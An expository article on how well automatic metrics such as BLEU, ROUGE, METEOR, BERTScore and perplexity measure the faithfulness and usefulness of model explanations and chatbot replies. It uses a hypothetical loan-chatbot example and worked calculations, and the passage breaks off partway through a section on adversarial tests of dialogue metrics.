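# Why automatic dialogue metrics do not measure how well people understand a model, and what does

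## What it means to understand a model, and how evaluation came to rely on borrowed scores

Researchers who build chatbots and other text generators can judge the generated text by asking people or by computing a score. The best-known scores, BLEU and ROUGE, count the words that a generated text shares with one written by a person. Engineers designed them for machine translation and summarisation, and other researchers later applied them to chatbot replies and then to explanations of a model's behaviour. Unlike a translation, such an explanation should help a person understand the model better. Researchers have to test whether a count of shared words tracks that understanding.

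An imaginary bank uses a chatbot to handle loan applications. An applicant who started a new job 14 months ago asks for $15,000. The chatbot politely refuses, saying that their monthly debt payments are too high for their income. But the model behind the chatbot gives debt almost no weight, and rejects nearly everyone who has spent less than two years with their current employer.

The reply is good conversation because it is courteous, grammatical and on topic. The explanation is probably convincing too, since banks do refuse loans over debt. But the applicant still cannot tell what the system would do for somebody else. If asked about a neighbour with the same income and debts who has held one job for ten years, they will predict a refusal, but the model would approve the loan. Without the explanation they would have had to guess, and might have guessed right.

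### Plausible, faithful, useful for prediction

An explanation here is a text, a highlighted passage or a list of facts meant to help a person understand why a model gave an output. In the loan case, it is the remark about debt payments. A reference text is an answer or explanation written by a person, which researchers compare with the generated one. A loan officer might read the same application and write "existing debts too large for this income". The officer has never looked inside the model, so this reference text records why a person would refuse the loan. The chatbot's explanation closely matches the reference text but is wrong about why the model gave its output.

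Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties that many earlier papers had conflated: plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. The debt explanation is plausible but unfaithful, which they think may be the worst combination. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need one. Asking loan applicants whether the reason "seems accurate" would therefore still measure plausibility.

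A thought experiment in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) shows how far apart the two can be by keeping an explanation fixed and swapping the system behind it. If the bank installed a new model that did weigh debt heavily, the same sentence would become faithful with no change in wording. A score computed only from the explanation and a reference text therefore cannot measure faithfulness, since neither text changes in the swap.

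Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs, and they treat this as a sign that the person understands why the model produces its outputs. Others apply the term to explanations. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) defines simulatability as how well humans can predict a model's outputs from its explanations. In practice the two definitions overlap, because experimenters usually compare people's predictions with and without the explanation. The inputs must be new so that people don't already know the outcome. If applicants who had received a refusal letter "predicted" their own refusal, this would not show that they understand the model, so a better test is to ask them about a neighbour's application. Often the new input is a counterfactual, a changed version of the original,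 such as the same applicant with five more years in the job.

An explanation can be faithful without helping a person predict the model. A printout of every number inside the bank's model would be faithful, but it would not help any applicant predict anything. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) lists another property, utility, which is whether an explanation helps users reach their goals. Predicting the model can be one such goal, but the refused applicant more urgently needs to know what to change before applying again. Paying off debts because of this explanation would be wasted effort.

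### Highlighted words, selected facts and free text

Explanations of language models commonly take one of three forms, and Schuff and colleagues give an example of each.

- **Highlighted words** mark the parts of the input that mattered most to the output. If a model labels the review "I like this movie" as positive, the explanation might highlight "like". One way to find such words is to delete each in turn and measure how much the output changes.
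- **Selected facts** are sentences picked from a longer source as evidence. Asked for the area of the desert around the town of Ghanzi, a system answers 900,000 km² and selects two sentences, one placing Ghanzi in the middle of the Kalahari and one giving the Kalahari's size.
- **Free text** is a newly written reason. A model decides that "a man is touching a truck" follows from a description of a man leaning over a pickup truck, and adds that leaning over the truck implies touching it.

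The bank could highlight "14 months" on the application form, select the two lines about employment, or write a sentence. Sun treats chain-of-thought reasoning, the step-by-step text that a model generates before its answer, as a separate form. It is also free text, but researchers introduced it mainly to make answers more accurate, and it also serves as an explanation.

Researchers score all of these automatically. For highlights and selected facts, they usually measure overlap with the words or sentences that human annotators marked. They have more options for free text. An overlap score, such as BLEU, ROUGE or METEOR, counts the words or word sequences that a text shares with a reference text. An embedding-based score, such as BERTScore or BLEURT, compares a neural network's numerical representations of the text and its reference, so "loan" and "credit" can count as close. Perplexity measures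 how well a language model predicts a text, with lower values meaning the text is more predictable. An LLM judge is a large language model that rates a text in place of a human. Any of these is a proxy score when researchers use it instead of directly measuring the human benefit it should track.

### BLEU, and what its first test established

In *BLEU* (2002), Papineni, Roukos and colleagues proposed an automatic metric, also called BLEU, as an "understudy" for human judges of translation. They wrote that human evaluations could take months and used labour that could not be reused, while developers needed to check the effect of daily changes to their systems. They assumed that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one. A program can measure that closeness in moments, at almost no cost, and it returns the same number every time.

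*BLEU: a Method for Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation* compared BLEU scores with human ratings for five sets of English translations of Chinese news. Three sets came from commercial programs and two from people, one of whom was a native speaker of neither language. Ten native English speakers and ten native Chinese speakers rated a sample of the translations from 1 to 5. BLEU and the judges ranked the five sets in the same order, although the Chinese speakers' ratings did not reliably distinguish between the two human translators.

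Rank correlation measures this kind of agreement on a scale from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). The table gives the order that Papineni and colleagues reported, followed by two invented scores for comparison.

| | Judges | BLEU | Invented: two programs swapped | Invented: best translator placed last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, native English speaker | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Human, non-native speaker | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
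| Best program | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Middle program | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Weakest program | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Kendall's tau | | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Spearman's rho | | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |

Kendall's tau is the number of pairs in the same order as the judges' ranking minus the number reversed, divided by the total number of pairs. Five items form ten pairs, and swapping two neighbours reverses only one of them, so tau is (9 − 1)/10, or 0.8. Spearman's rho depends on how many places each item has moved and penalises long moves heavily, so one badly misplaced translator can bring it down to 0. Both ignore the size of the gaps between items. With only five items, even a perfect result is modest evidence, since a random ordering has a 1 in 120 chance of matching the judges'. Papineni and colleagues had evidence beyond the ordering, including a check that the differences in BLEU held up across 20 blocks of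 sentences.

A score is valid for a purpose when it measures what its users take it to measure. A score can be repeatable without being valid, as a count of commas would be if it were used to measure translation quality. The 2002 experiment was evidence that BLEU is valid for ranking translation systems. But Papineni and colleagues noted that BLEU only has to match human judgement on average over a test set, and that its scores for individual sentences will often differ from human judgement. Those differences are harmless for a developer choosing between two systems, but the loan applicant reads a single explanation, and the score for that explanation may be wrong.

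Validity also depends on what a score is correlated with. A score that agreed perfectly with people's ratings of how convincing explanations are would be a valid measure of plausibility. Raters would find the bank's misleading sentence convincing, and it would also get a high score.

### From translation to chat to explanations

In *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) trace the use of translation scores in dialogue to Ritter and colleagues, who in 2011 treated answering a Twitter message as translating it into a reply. They generated the replies with translation software and evaluated them with both BLEU and human raters. By 2015 other groups were using BLEU on neural chatbots, in one case with a single reference reply per message. Some work on chatbots also reported perplexity. Liu and colleagues object that overlap scores assume good replies share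 words with the reference. A source sentence limits its possible translations fairly tightly, but a chat message can have good replies that have nothing in common.

For *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) collected human-written explanations of why one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained a model to write such explanations and reported a perplexity of 10.58 and a BLEU score of 22.40 (on a scale of 0 to 100). Each test pair had three human explanations, and when they scored the third against the other two, it got 22.51. By BLEU, the model explained about as well as people did. They also graded the model's explanations by hand for the 80 of the first 100 test items that it had labelled correctly, and only about 35% of those explanations were correct. They concluded that BLEU was not reliable for their task and relied on human evaluation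 from then on.

Papers kept reporting BLEU for explanations despite the earlier verdict against it. *WT5?!* (2020) credits Camburu and colleagues with proposing the metric for this use. It also applies BLEU to a second dataset, of common-sense questions, but warns about the reference texts there. For a question about what one fills with ink to print, where the answer is "printer", the human-written explanation was "health complications". *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?* (2021) reported BLEU for explanations "following prior work", though it added BLEURT and human ratings.

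Research on models that answer questions about images also borrowed its scores. *Faithful Multimodal Explanation for Visual Question Answering* (2018) compared generated explanations with human ones using BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE and two scores from image captioning, CIDEr and SPICE. Luo, Ivison and colleagues, in *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2021), found that papers in this area generally report all five, and the review *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025) still lists them. *I don't understand! Evaluation methods for natural language explanations* (2021) noted that little work had examined whether explanations improve the user's understanding.

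Convenience explains much of this. Once a dataset has reference texts, anyone can score a new system in minutes without recruiting participants, and can compare the result with every earlier paper. A single number also makes it possible to rank systems on a public leaderboard. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) describe "metric inertia" in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*. They used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 papers on text generation, published from 2020 to 2025, and checked samples by hand. About 95% of the papers used automatic metrics, and BLEU was still the most frequent one for dialogue. The share using LLM judges rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, while the share using human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% over the whole period. In a hand-checked sample of 50, the papers named the quality a metric was measuring in only 21 to 36% of mentions,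 and readers need to know that quality to judge whether the score is valid.

### With real users, with volunteers, or with nobody

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) had already proposed sorting evaluations of explanations by who takes part and what they do.

Application-grounded evaluation tests real users on a real task. Lawyers might examine the bank's actual loan decisions for discrimination, with and without the model's explanations, and evaluators would measure how much discrimination the lawyers find. As a demanding baseline, Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend measuring how much human-written explanations help with the same task. Application-grounded evaluation gives the most direct evidence but is also the most expensive. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language models, reports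 that researchers in that field rarely attempt it.

Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but simplifies the task so that volunteers without special training can take part. They might choose the better of two explanations, or read an explanation and a loan application and predict the model's decision, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call forward simulation. In their counterfactual simulation, people say what would have to change for the model to approve the loan. Hase and Bansal instead asked people to predict the model's output for an edited input, because such answers are easier to collect in large numbers. Choosing the better explanation tests plausibility, while the prediction tasks test whether the reader has learned something about the model.

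Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a formal measure as a stand-in for the quality of an explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the stand-in, but they also allow it when a method is immature or human experiments would be unethical. Scoring explanations with BLEU is this kind of evaluation, but BLEU was validated on translation, and when Camburu and colleagues checked it on explanations in 2018, the results counted against it.

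## What overlap scores and perplexity compute, and what the calculation leaves out

Suppose the bank installs another model, which refuses every applicant from certain postcodes, regardless of income. A loan officer who doesn't know how the model works reads one rejected application, notices the modest salary and writes a reference text: "The loan was refused because the income was too low." Two text generators then produce explanations for the applicant.

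- Candidate A: "The loan was refused because the income was too small."
- Candidate B: "Applicants from this postcode are turned down whatever they earn."

Only candidate B is true of this model. Someone who reads it can predict that the model will also refuse a neighbour who earns twice as much, while a reader of candidate A will expect the neighbour to get the loan. On a scale from 0 to 1, BLEU gives A about 0.88 and B exactly 0. (Many papers multiply the score by 100, as Camburu and colleagues did.)

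### How BLEU arrives at 0.88 and 0

BLEU compares n-grams, runs of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, the precision pₙ is the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Candidate A has ten words, and all but "small" occur in the reference, so p₁ is 9/10. It has nine two-word runs, and only "too small" does not occur in the reference, so p₂ is 8/9. Similarly, p₃ is 7/8 and p₄ is 6/7.

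A plain count would be easy to exploit. The text "the the the the" would get a perfect p₁ because "the" occurs in the reference. Papineni and colleagues therefore clip the count, crediting each n-gram at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. "The" occurs there twice, so p₁ falls to 2/4. With several references, the limit is the highest count in any one of them.

Precision also favours very short texts. "The loan was refused" consists entirely of matching runs, so all four of its precisions are 1, though it gives no reason at all. BLEU corrects for this with a brevity penalty, BP, which depends on the candidate's length c and the reference's length r:

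BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise

For the four-word text, BP is e^(1 − 10/4), or about 0.22. The full score multiplies the penalty by the geometric mean of the precisions, which for four numbers is the fourth root of their product:

BLEU-4 = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Candidate A is as long as the reference, so its penalty is 1. Its precisions multiply to 0.6, and the fourth root of that is 0.88. Candidate B shares no words with the reference, so every precision is 0.

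BLEU adds up the matches from all the texts in a test set before dividing. *METEOR* (Banerjee and Lavie, 2005) points out that BLEU's geometric mean is 0 whenever one of the precisions is 0, so scores for single sentences can be meaningless. "Refused since the income was low" gives the officer's own reason and takes five of its six words from the reference, but it contains no matching run of four words, so it also gets 0. Smoothed versions of BLEU replace the zeros with small numbers, which would lift candidate B slightly but leave it far below A.

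It makes no difference to A's score which wrong word it ends in. "Too high" would also get 0.88, as would "too purple".

### ROUGE and METEOR

*ROUGE* (Lin, 2004) scores summaries by recall, because a summary can fail by leaving things out. ROUGE-N divides the number of matching n-grams by the number in the reference, whereas BLEU divides by the number in the candidate. Candidate A gets a ROUGE-1 of 9/10 and a ROUGE-2 of 8/9.

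Another version, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The score combines recall, which is the length of that series divided by the length of the reference, and precision, which is its length divided by the length of the candidate. Lin shows why order matters with the reference "police killed the gunman". "Police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share one two-word run with it, "the gunman", so ROUGE-2 gives them the same score. ROUGE-L gives the first 0.75 and the second 0.5, even though the second reverses who killed whom.

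METEOR pairs up individual words. It first pairs identical words, then words with the same stem, such as "computer" and "computers", and then synonyms. From the pairs it computes precision P and recall R and combines them in a way that puts most of the weight on recall:

F = 10PR / (R + 9P)

METEOR then reduces F by a penalty for broken-up matches. It groups the paired words into chunks, which are unbroken stretches of words in the same order in both texts. The penalty is 0.5 × (chunks / paired words)³. In Banerjee and Lavie's example, the system's translation is "the president spoke to the audience" and the reference adds "then" after "president". All six words match, in two chunks, which gives an F of 0.87, a penalty of about 0.02 and a final score of 0.85.

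Banerjee and Lavie tested METEOR on translations. When they averaged scores over each system's translations from Chinese, METEOR had a correlation of 0.964 with human ratings, compared with 0.817 for BLEU. When they compared scores and ratings sentence by sentence, METEOR's average correlation was 0.331 for Chinese and 0.347 for Arabic. So even for translation, METEOR was a weak guide to the quality of a single sentence.

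The table shows the scores of four explanations of the refusal. ROUGE-1 scores are recall, ROUGE-L weights precision and recall equally, and METEOR matches only identical words.

| Explanation | True of the model? | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The loan was refused because the income was too small | No | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Refused since the income was low | No | 0 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
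| Applicants from this postcode are turned down whatever they earn | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The loan was refused not because the income was too low | Yes | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The last explanation is true and contradicts the reference, but it gets the maximum ROUGE-1 score because it contains every word of the reference. A true explanation can score anywhere from 0 to 1 depending on how much of the officer's wording it reuses, so overlap scores are not biased against true explanations.

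### Scores from trained networks

Many sentences can express the same reason, but metrics that match words can score a paraphrase below a sentence that means something else. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with the reference sentence "people like foreign cars". BLEU and METEOR both score "people like visiting places abroad" above the paraphrase "consumers prefer imported cars".

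BERTScore replaces exact matches with degrees of similarity. It uses BERT, a neural network that turns each word or piece of a word into a vector (a list of numbers) that also reflects the surrounding words. The similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. For each word in the reference, the program finds the most similar word in the candidate, and the average of these similarities is the recall:

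R = (1 / number of reference words) × Σ (highest similarity to any candidate word)

Precision instead matches each candidate word to the most similar reference word. The usual score, F1, is 2PR / (P + R). Users can also give rare words more weight, since these tend to carry more of the meaning.

Zhang and colleagues mention another weakness of BLEU that matters particularly for explanations. If a text swaps cause and effect, with "B because A" in place of "A because B", its BLEU score drops only a little, especially when the two clauses are long, because most of the n-grams lie inside the clauses and don't change. BERT's vectors depend on context, so they can reflect the swap.

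In the loan example, BERTScore would probably raise candidate A's score, since "small" and "low" are close in meaning here. Candidate B would no longer get 0, because "earn" is related to "income" and "turned down" to "refused". But nothing in the reference resembles "postcode", so the word that makes B informative lowers B's precision.

*BLEURT* (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) trains a network to predict the rating a person would give. The network takes the reference and the candidate together and outputs a number, and training reduces the squared difference between that number and the human rating. Human ratings are scarce, typically a few thousand, so Sellam and colleagues first trained the network on 6.5 million altered Wikipedia sentences. They altered the sentences by dropping words, filling gaps with a language model, or translating them into another language and back. In this first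 stage, the network learned to predict several automatic signals for each pair of sentences, including whether one contradicts the other and the pair's BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore values.

On sentences translated into English for a 2017 competition, BLEURT's scores correlated with human ratings much more strongly than word matching did. Its average Kendall's tau with the ratings was 0.625, against 0.324 for a sentence-level BLEU and 0.580 for the best version of BERTScore. But the raters were judging translations, and the reference alone is enough to recognise a good translation.

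### Perplexity

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word in a text. The surprisal of the word that actually follows is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it, so an expected word has a surprisal near 0 and a rare one a high value. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal over the N words of the text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(word | the words before it) )

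If a language model assigns the words of a three-word text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the average surprisal (in natural logarithms) is 1.386 and the perplexity is 4. The perplexity would be the same if each word had been one of four equally likely options. The lowest possible perplexity is 1, which occurs when the model assigns every word a probability of 1.

Researchers judge a language model by computing its perplexity on correct or human-written text. They also use perplexity to judge texts, by holding one language model fixed and computing its perplexity on each text. They treat a lower value as a sign of fluency. Judging texts this way requires no reference, which is convenient for explanations because people have written references for few of the models that need explaining, but it can indicate only fluency. Candidate A gives a reason that banks often give, so it may well have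 a lower perplexity than candidate B.

### Replacing the model behind the explanation

All these scores depend on at most three things: the text of the explanation, one or more reference texts, and a scoring model such as BERT. Zhang and colleagues define a metric for generated text as a function that takes a reference and a candidate text and returns a number. The calculation does not include the model being explained.

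Schuff and colleagues' thought experiment about swapping the system therefore applies to all of these metrics. If the bank replaces its postcode model with one that refuses people on low incomes, candidate A becomes true and candidate B becomes false, but their scores stay at 0.88 and 0.

This limits any score of this kind, whatever its formula. The score must rank A above B for both banks, rank B above A for both, or give them a tie. If it ranks one higher, that ranking is correct for one bank and wrong for the other. Across a collection in which the two kinds of bank are equally common, the score picks out the true explanation half the time, which is no better than chance.

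Real collections may be less evenly balanced. If nine in ten of the models that reject such applicants do so over income, and the score favours the officer's reason, the explanation that scores higher will be the true one nine times in ten. A proxy score can therefore correlate with faithfulness wherever models mostly use the same reasons as people. But the correlation would depend on which models were in the collection, and it would not hold for the tenth bank, whose applicants and regulators have the most to learn from a true explanation. These scores cannot detect an unfaithful explanation. How well they agree with people's ratings of explanations is a separate question that only measurement can answer.

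The calculation also leaves out what the reader already believes, so candidate B gets the same score however much the reader learns from it. An applicant who already suspects that the bank rejects her whole district learns little from candidate B, while her neighbour, who thought he was refused because of his salary, learns a lot.

### Three ways to repair the scores

Collecting more references helps with variety of wording. Lin's program and METEOR both compare a text with each reference and keep the best result, so if a second officer writes "she does not earn enough", an explanation in those words will no longer be marked down. But the second officer has not seen the model either, and more references from people who haven't seen it will mostly add more ways of saying that the income was too low.

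Suppose one of them suspected the truth and wrote candidate B word for word. B would then get a BLEU score of 1, while A would keep its 0.88 from the first reference. Both explanations would score well although they contradict each other, and the small gap between them would only reflect that B copies its reference exactly. Adding references lets more explanations score well, but it doesn't show which reference is right about the model.

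Learned scores such as BERTScore and BLEURT also handle paraphrase better, without needing extra references. In the loan example this makes the problem slightly worse, because the more closely a score matches "too small" with "too low", the closer the false explanation comes to full marks. A version of BLEURT retrained on people's ratings of explanations would still measure only plausibility if the raters had not examined the model.

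The third remedy is to check the reference against the model before using it. The bank could submit copies of the application with different postcodes and salaries, find that only the postcode changes the outcome, and write a new reference: "Applicants from this postcode are refused regardless of income." Candidate B now gets a BLEU score of 0.39, from precisions of 5/10, 4/9, 3/8 and 2/7, and candidate A gets 0, which is the right ranking. If the bank changed its model and repeated the checks, the reference would change as well.

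This answers the argument from replacing the model, because the reference now includes information about the model. But the bank has to get that information from experiments, which it must repeat for each new model and often for each new kind of application. Overlap is also still a crude way to use the information. Inserting "not" before "refused" in the new reference makes the explanation false, yet it scores higher than candidate B because it reuses every word of the reference.

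Checking an explanation's facts directly avoids the problem of wording. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (Cedro and Martens, 2026) describes a framework by Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues that compares generated explanations with attribution scores, which estimate how far each input feature pushed the prediction up or down. The framework tests whether an explanation gets the features' ranking, direction and values right. This check gives information about the model, but it is only as good as the attribution scores. It does not test whether anyone who reads the explanation can predict what the model will do next.

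### Confident mistakes at low perplexity

Perplexity has tracked people's ratings of some chatbots well, but a model can have very low perplexity on an answer it gets wrong. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a wide class of transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, using the task of copying a string of 0s and 1s.

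The proof starts from a model that confidently copies some string however long it gets. It then flips one bit in a long version of that string. An earlier theorem shows that, for this class of models, two long inputs produce almost the same output probabilities if they end in the same symbol and differ in a small enough share of their symbols. The model therefore still writes out the original string and gets one bit wrong. Perplexity averages over every position, so this error affects it less as the string gets longer.

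For example, suppose the model gives a probability of 0.999 to each bit it copies correctly and 0.001 to the correct value of the flipped bit. The perplexity of the correct answer is 2.0 for 10 bits but 1.008 for 1,000 bits, which is close to the perfect value of 1 even though the model's copy is still wrong. Veličković and colleagues saw the same trend in a small transformer they trained to copy and, with more noise, in Google's general language model Gemma 3 4B.

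They also found a problem that has nothing to do with length. A model's perplexity depends on its confidence as well as its accuracy, and the logarithm makes confident errors very costly. If a model answers yes-or-no questions with accuracy a and always gives its chosen answer the probability q, then

log perplexity = −a × log q − (1 − a) × log(1 − q)

A model that is right 80% of the time with a confidence of 0.8 has a perplexity of 1.65, while one that is right 88% of the time with a confidence of 0.99 has a perplexity of 1.75. Choosing the model with the lower perplexity would therefore mean choosing the less accurate one.

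Veličković and colleagues tested how often this happens in practice by training a transformer to determine whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, saving a copy every 100 training steps. On new strings of up to 16 bits, the lengths used in training, copies with lower perplexity were more accurate, with a correlation of −0.94. On 128-bit strings, copies with lower perplexity tended to be less accurate, and the most accurate copy had one of the worst perplexities.

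These experiments were about choosing between models and did not involve explanations, but perplexity averages over words in the same way when it is computed on an explanation. Replacing "postcode" with "income" in a hundred-word paragraph about a loan changes the probabilities of only a few words, and either word would be unsurprising there.

### Templates, tautologies and narratives

Cedro and Martens computed the perplexity of explanations. They trained models on six datasets, including ones on credit applications, strokes and reoffending, and took 30 predictions from each. They used SHAP, an attribution method, to estimate each feature's contribution, and gave the results to several systems that put them into words. One system, TalkToModel, fills in fixed templates of the form "X is the most important feature and has a positive influence". Other systems used GPT-4.1 to write the text.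 Perplexity was calculated from the probabilities that a separate language model, Llama 3.1 8B, assigned to the text.

The templates had the lowest perplexity. TalkToModel's ranged from 3.71 to 5.05 across the datasets, while GPT-4.1's texts ranged from 7.07 to 22.67. A template explanation about a credit applicant shows why. It lists one feature per sentence, in the same form each time. Its perplexity was 491 after the first sentence, 65 after the second, 18 after the third and 4.65 after the sixth. Once the language model has the pattern in its context, it can predict almost every word except the feature's name and value, so ranking explanations by perplexity would reward this repetition.

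Cedro and Martens then wrote a text that explains nothing, with sentences such as "the outcome is what it is, because the model made a prediction". They used perplexity and four measures based on word counts to compare it with a real narrative explanation of the credit decision.

| Measure | Tautology | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (lower counts as better) | 17.37 | 15.10 |
| Share of two-word runs that are distinct | 0.94 | 0.92 |
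| Share of words that are distinct | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Share of words that are verbs | 0.19 | 0.104 |
| Share of words that are connectives, such as "because" | 0.13 | 0.096 |

The tautology does better on three of the five measures and slightly worse on the other two. A system could therefore get good values on all five without explaining anything, which matters if developers tune their systems to raise the scores. Cedro and Martens built this single text to score well, so it does not show how often such failures occur.

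In response, Cedro and Martens propose seven metrics of how far an explanation forms a narrative, that is, a connected account of why the model made its prediction. One of them, the Continuous Structure Rate, measures how much the perplexity rises when a program shuffles the sentences:

(perplexity after shuffling − original perplexity) / original perplexity

Each sentence in a narrative builds on the one before, so shuffling the sentences should make the text much harder to predict, whereas a list of features can go in almost any order. When the sentences were shuffled, perplexity rose 52% for the connected account of the credit decision, from 15.10 to 22.89, and 40% for the list, from 4.65 to 6.49. The difference was less clear on the reoffending data, where perplexity rose 13% for explanations from XAIstories, which prompts GPT-4.1 for a story, and 15% for a version of the templates.

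Another of the seven, the Fluency-Diversity Rate, is meant to stop repetitive texts from benefiting from their low perplexity. It squares the share of distinct two-word runs and divides by the logarithm of the perplexity. The connected account gets 0.92² / ln 15.10, or 0.31, and the list gets 0.25. Cedro and Martens do not report this rate for their tautology, but their published figures for it give 0.94² / ln 17.37, or 0.31, so the meaningless text scores the same as the real explanation.

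As a group, the seven metrics gave the templates lower scores than the GPT-4.1 narratives more consistently than the older measures did. But they too are computed from the text alone, so they can miss errors about the model. For one 22-year-old applicant, two versions of a system called Explingo produced conflicting accounts from the same attribution scores. One stated that the applicant's young age contributed to a higher risk classification, and the other that it slightly reduced the risk. At most one can be right about the direction, and no metric in the study uses the model or the attribution scores to check either account.

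Cedro and Martens did not test any of the seven metrics on readers either. They derived the metrics from research on how people follow stories, and they leave it to future user studies to test whether explanations with higher scores are easier to understand or lead to more accurate decisions.

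## Comparing the scores with people's ratings of chatbot replies

Papineni and colleagues had checked BLEU against people's ratings of translations. In 2016, Liu and colleagues made the same kind of check for chatbots, using conversations from Twitter, where people mostly chat, and from the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus, where they help one another with technical problems on the Ubuntu operating system.

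Liu and colleagues took 20 conversations from each source and collected five possible replies to each conversation. One was a random line from elsewhere in the data, one came from a person, and three came from chatbots. Twenty-five volunteers from a university computer science department rated all 200 replies from 1 (not appropriate or sensible) to 5 (very reasonable). The researchers dropped two volunteers whose ratings agreed too little with the others'.

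They then scored each reply against the one that followed in the original conversation. Besides BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE-L, they tested three embedding-based scores that used Word2Vec, an older method than BERT that gives each word the same vector in every context. The table shows each score's correlation (Spearman's rho) with the ratings.

| Score | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
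| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Embeddings, average of all words | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| Embeddings, best match for each word | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Embeddings, most extreme values | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| One half of the volunteers against the other | 0.95 | 0.96 |

BLEU-2, which uses only single words and pairs of adjacent words, had the highest correlation with people's ratings on Twitter, at 0.36. The sample was 100 replies, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.17 to 0.52. On Ubuntu, Liu and colleagues could not distinguish any score's correlation from zero. The volunteers largely agreed on which replies were good, so noisy ratings do not explain the low correlations.

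Liu and colleagues attribute the weak correlation with people's ratings to the variety of good replies. In one example, somebody suggests going to see a movie. The reply in the data is "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active." A chatbot's "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" is just as reasonable but gets a BLEU score of 0. Longer runs of words match even less often. Only four replies had a BLEU-4 score above a billionth, so nearly all of BLEU-4's correlation came from the small numbers that smoothing substitutes for zeros. BLEU-2's correlation depended partly on words that carry little meaning, and on Twitter it fell to 0.20 when Liu and colleagues removed punctuation and common words such as "the".

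The embedding-based scores also erred in the opposite direction. After a Twitter user wrote that they had never felt sadder, these scores favoured the reply "i'm just so happy for you", perhaps because "happy" has a similar embedding to "welcome", a word in the real reply. Yet the same scores had separated newer chatbots from simple baselines by clear margins, which a developer could easily have taken as a sign that the scores worked. Liu and colleagues concluded that nobody should use a metric on a new task before checking it against human judgement on that task.

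### A task with fewer good answers

Liu and colleagues thought BLEU might do better where the content of a reply is fixed in advance. They mentioned a system by Wen and colleagues that writes a sentence from a list of facts, such as a restaurant's name, area and price range, but they did not test it.

Novikova, Dušek and colleagues (2017), in *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG*, tested Wen's system and two others. They applied 21 automatic measures to 2,460 sentences about restaurants and hotels. Three crowd workers rated each sentence from 1 to 6 for informativeness, naturalness and overall quality. No measure reached a moderate correlation with any of the ratings. For Wen's system, no word-based measure correlated above 0.17 with any rating. The highest correlation in the study was 0.33, between one system's informativeness ratings and the number of words in its sentences.

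The variety of possible wordings was still a problem for the overlap scores. Given the facts that a hotel is called the Donatello and has internet, one system wrote "well there is a hotel with internet access called the donatello". People typically rated this 6 out of 6. The overlap scores, converted to the same scale, averaged 1.4, because the closest reference text was "the donatello has internet".

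Novikova and colleagues also found that the scores were more useful for identifying bad sentences than for separating average ones from good ones. Among sentences that people rated as uninformative, the word-based measures correlated with the ratings at 0.3 to 0.5. Among the rest, the correlations barely reached 0.2. At most 7% of the sentences had low ratings, so the scores were most useful for a small part of the output, which shrinks as systems improve. Averages over a whole system were more reliable, as they had been for BLEU in translation. On all three datasets, the system whose sentences overlapped more with the references also got higher informativeness ratings.

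### Scores that learn from conversations

Liu and colleagues also hoped for a score that is trained to rate replies and takes the conversation into account. ADEM, a neural network trained on human ratings, was an early attempt. *Re-Evaluating ADEM* showed that reversing a reply's word order could be enough to make ADEM score it wrongly.

*Explaining Dialogue Evaluation Metrics using Adversarial Behavioral Analysis* (Khalid and Lee, 2022) describes a more systematic test. A program takes a real conversation and changes the last reply in one of 12 ways. In one conversation, a witness to a bank robbery says that a man came in with a gun, and is then asked whether they saw his face. The program replaces the original answer, "No. He had a mask on," with "I did not see a man come in with a gun."

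Most of the changes make the reply worse, so a good metric should give it a lower score. A few, such as a natural paraphrase, are harmless and should leave the score about the same. The error rate is the share of cases in which the score does not follow this pattern. Khalid and Lee used 100 altered conversations for each type of change in each dataset.

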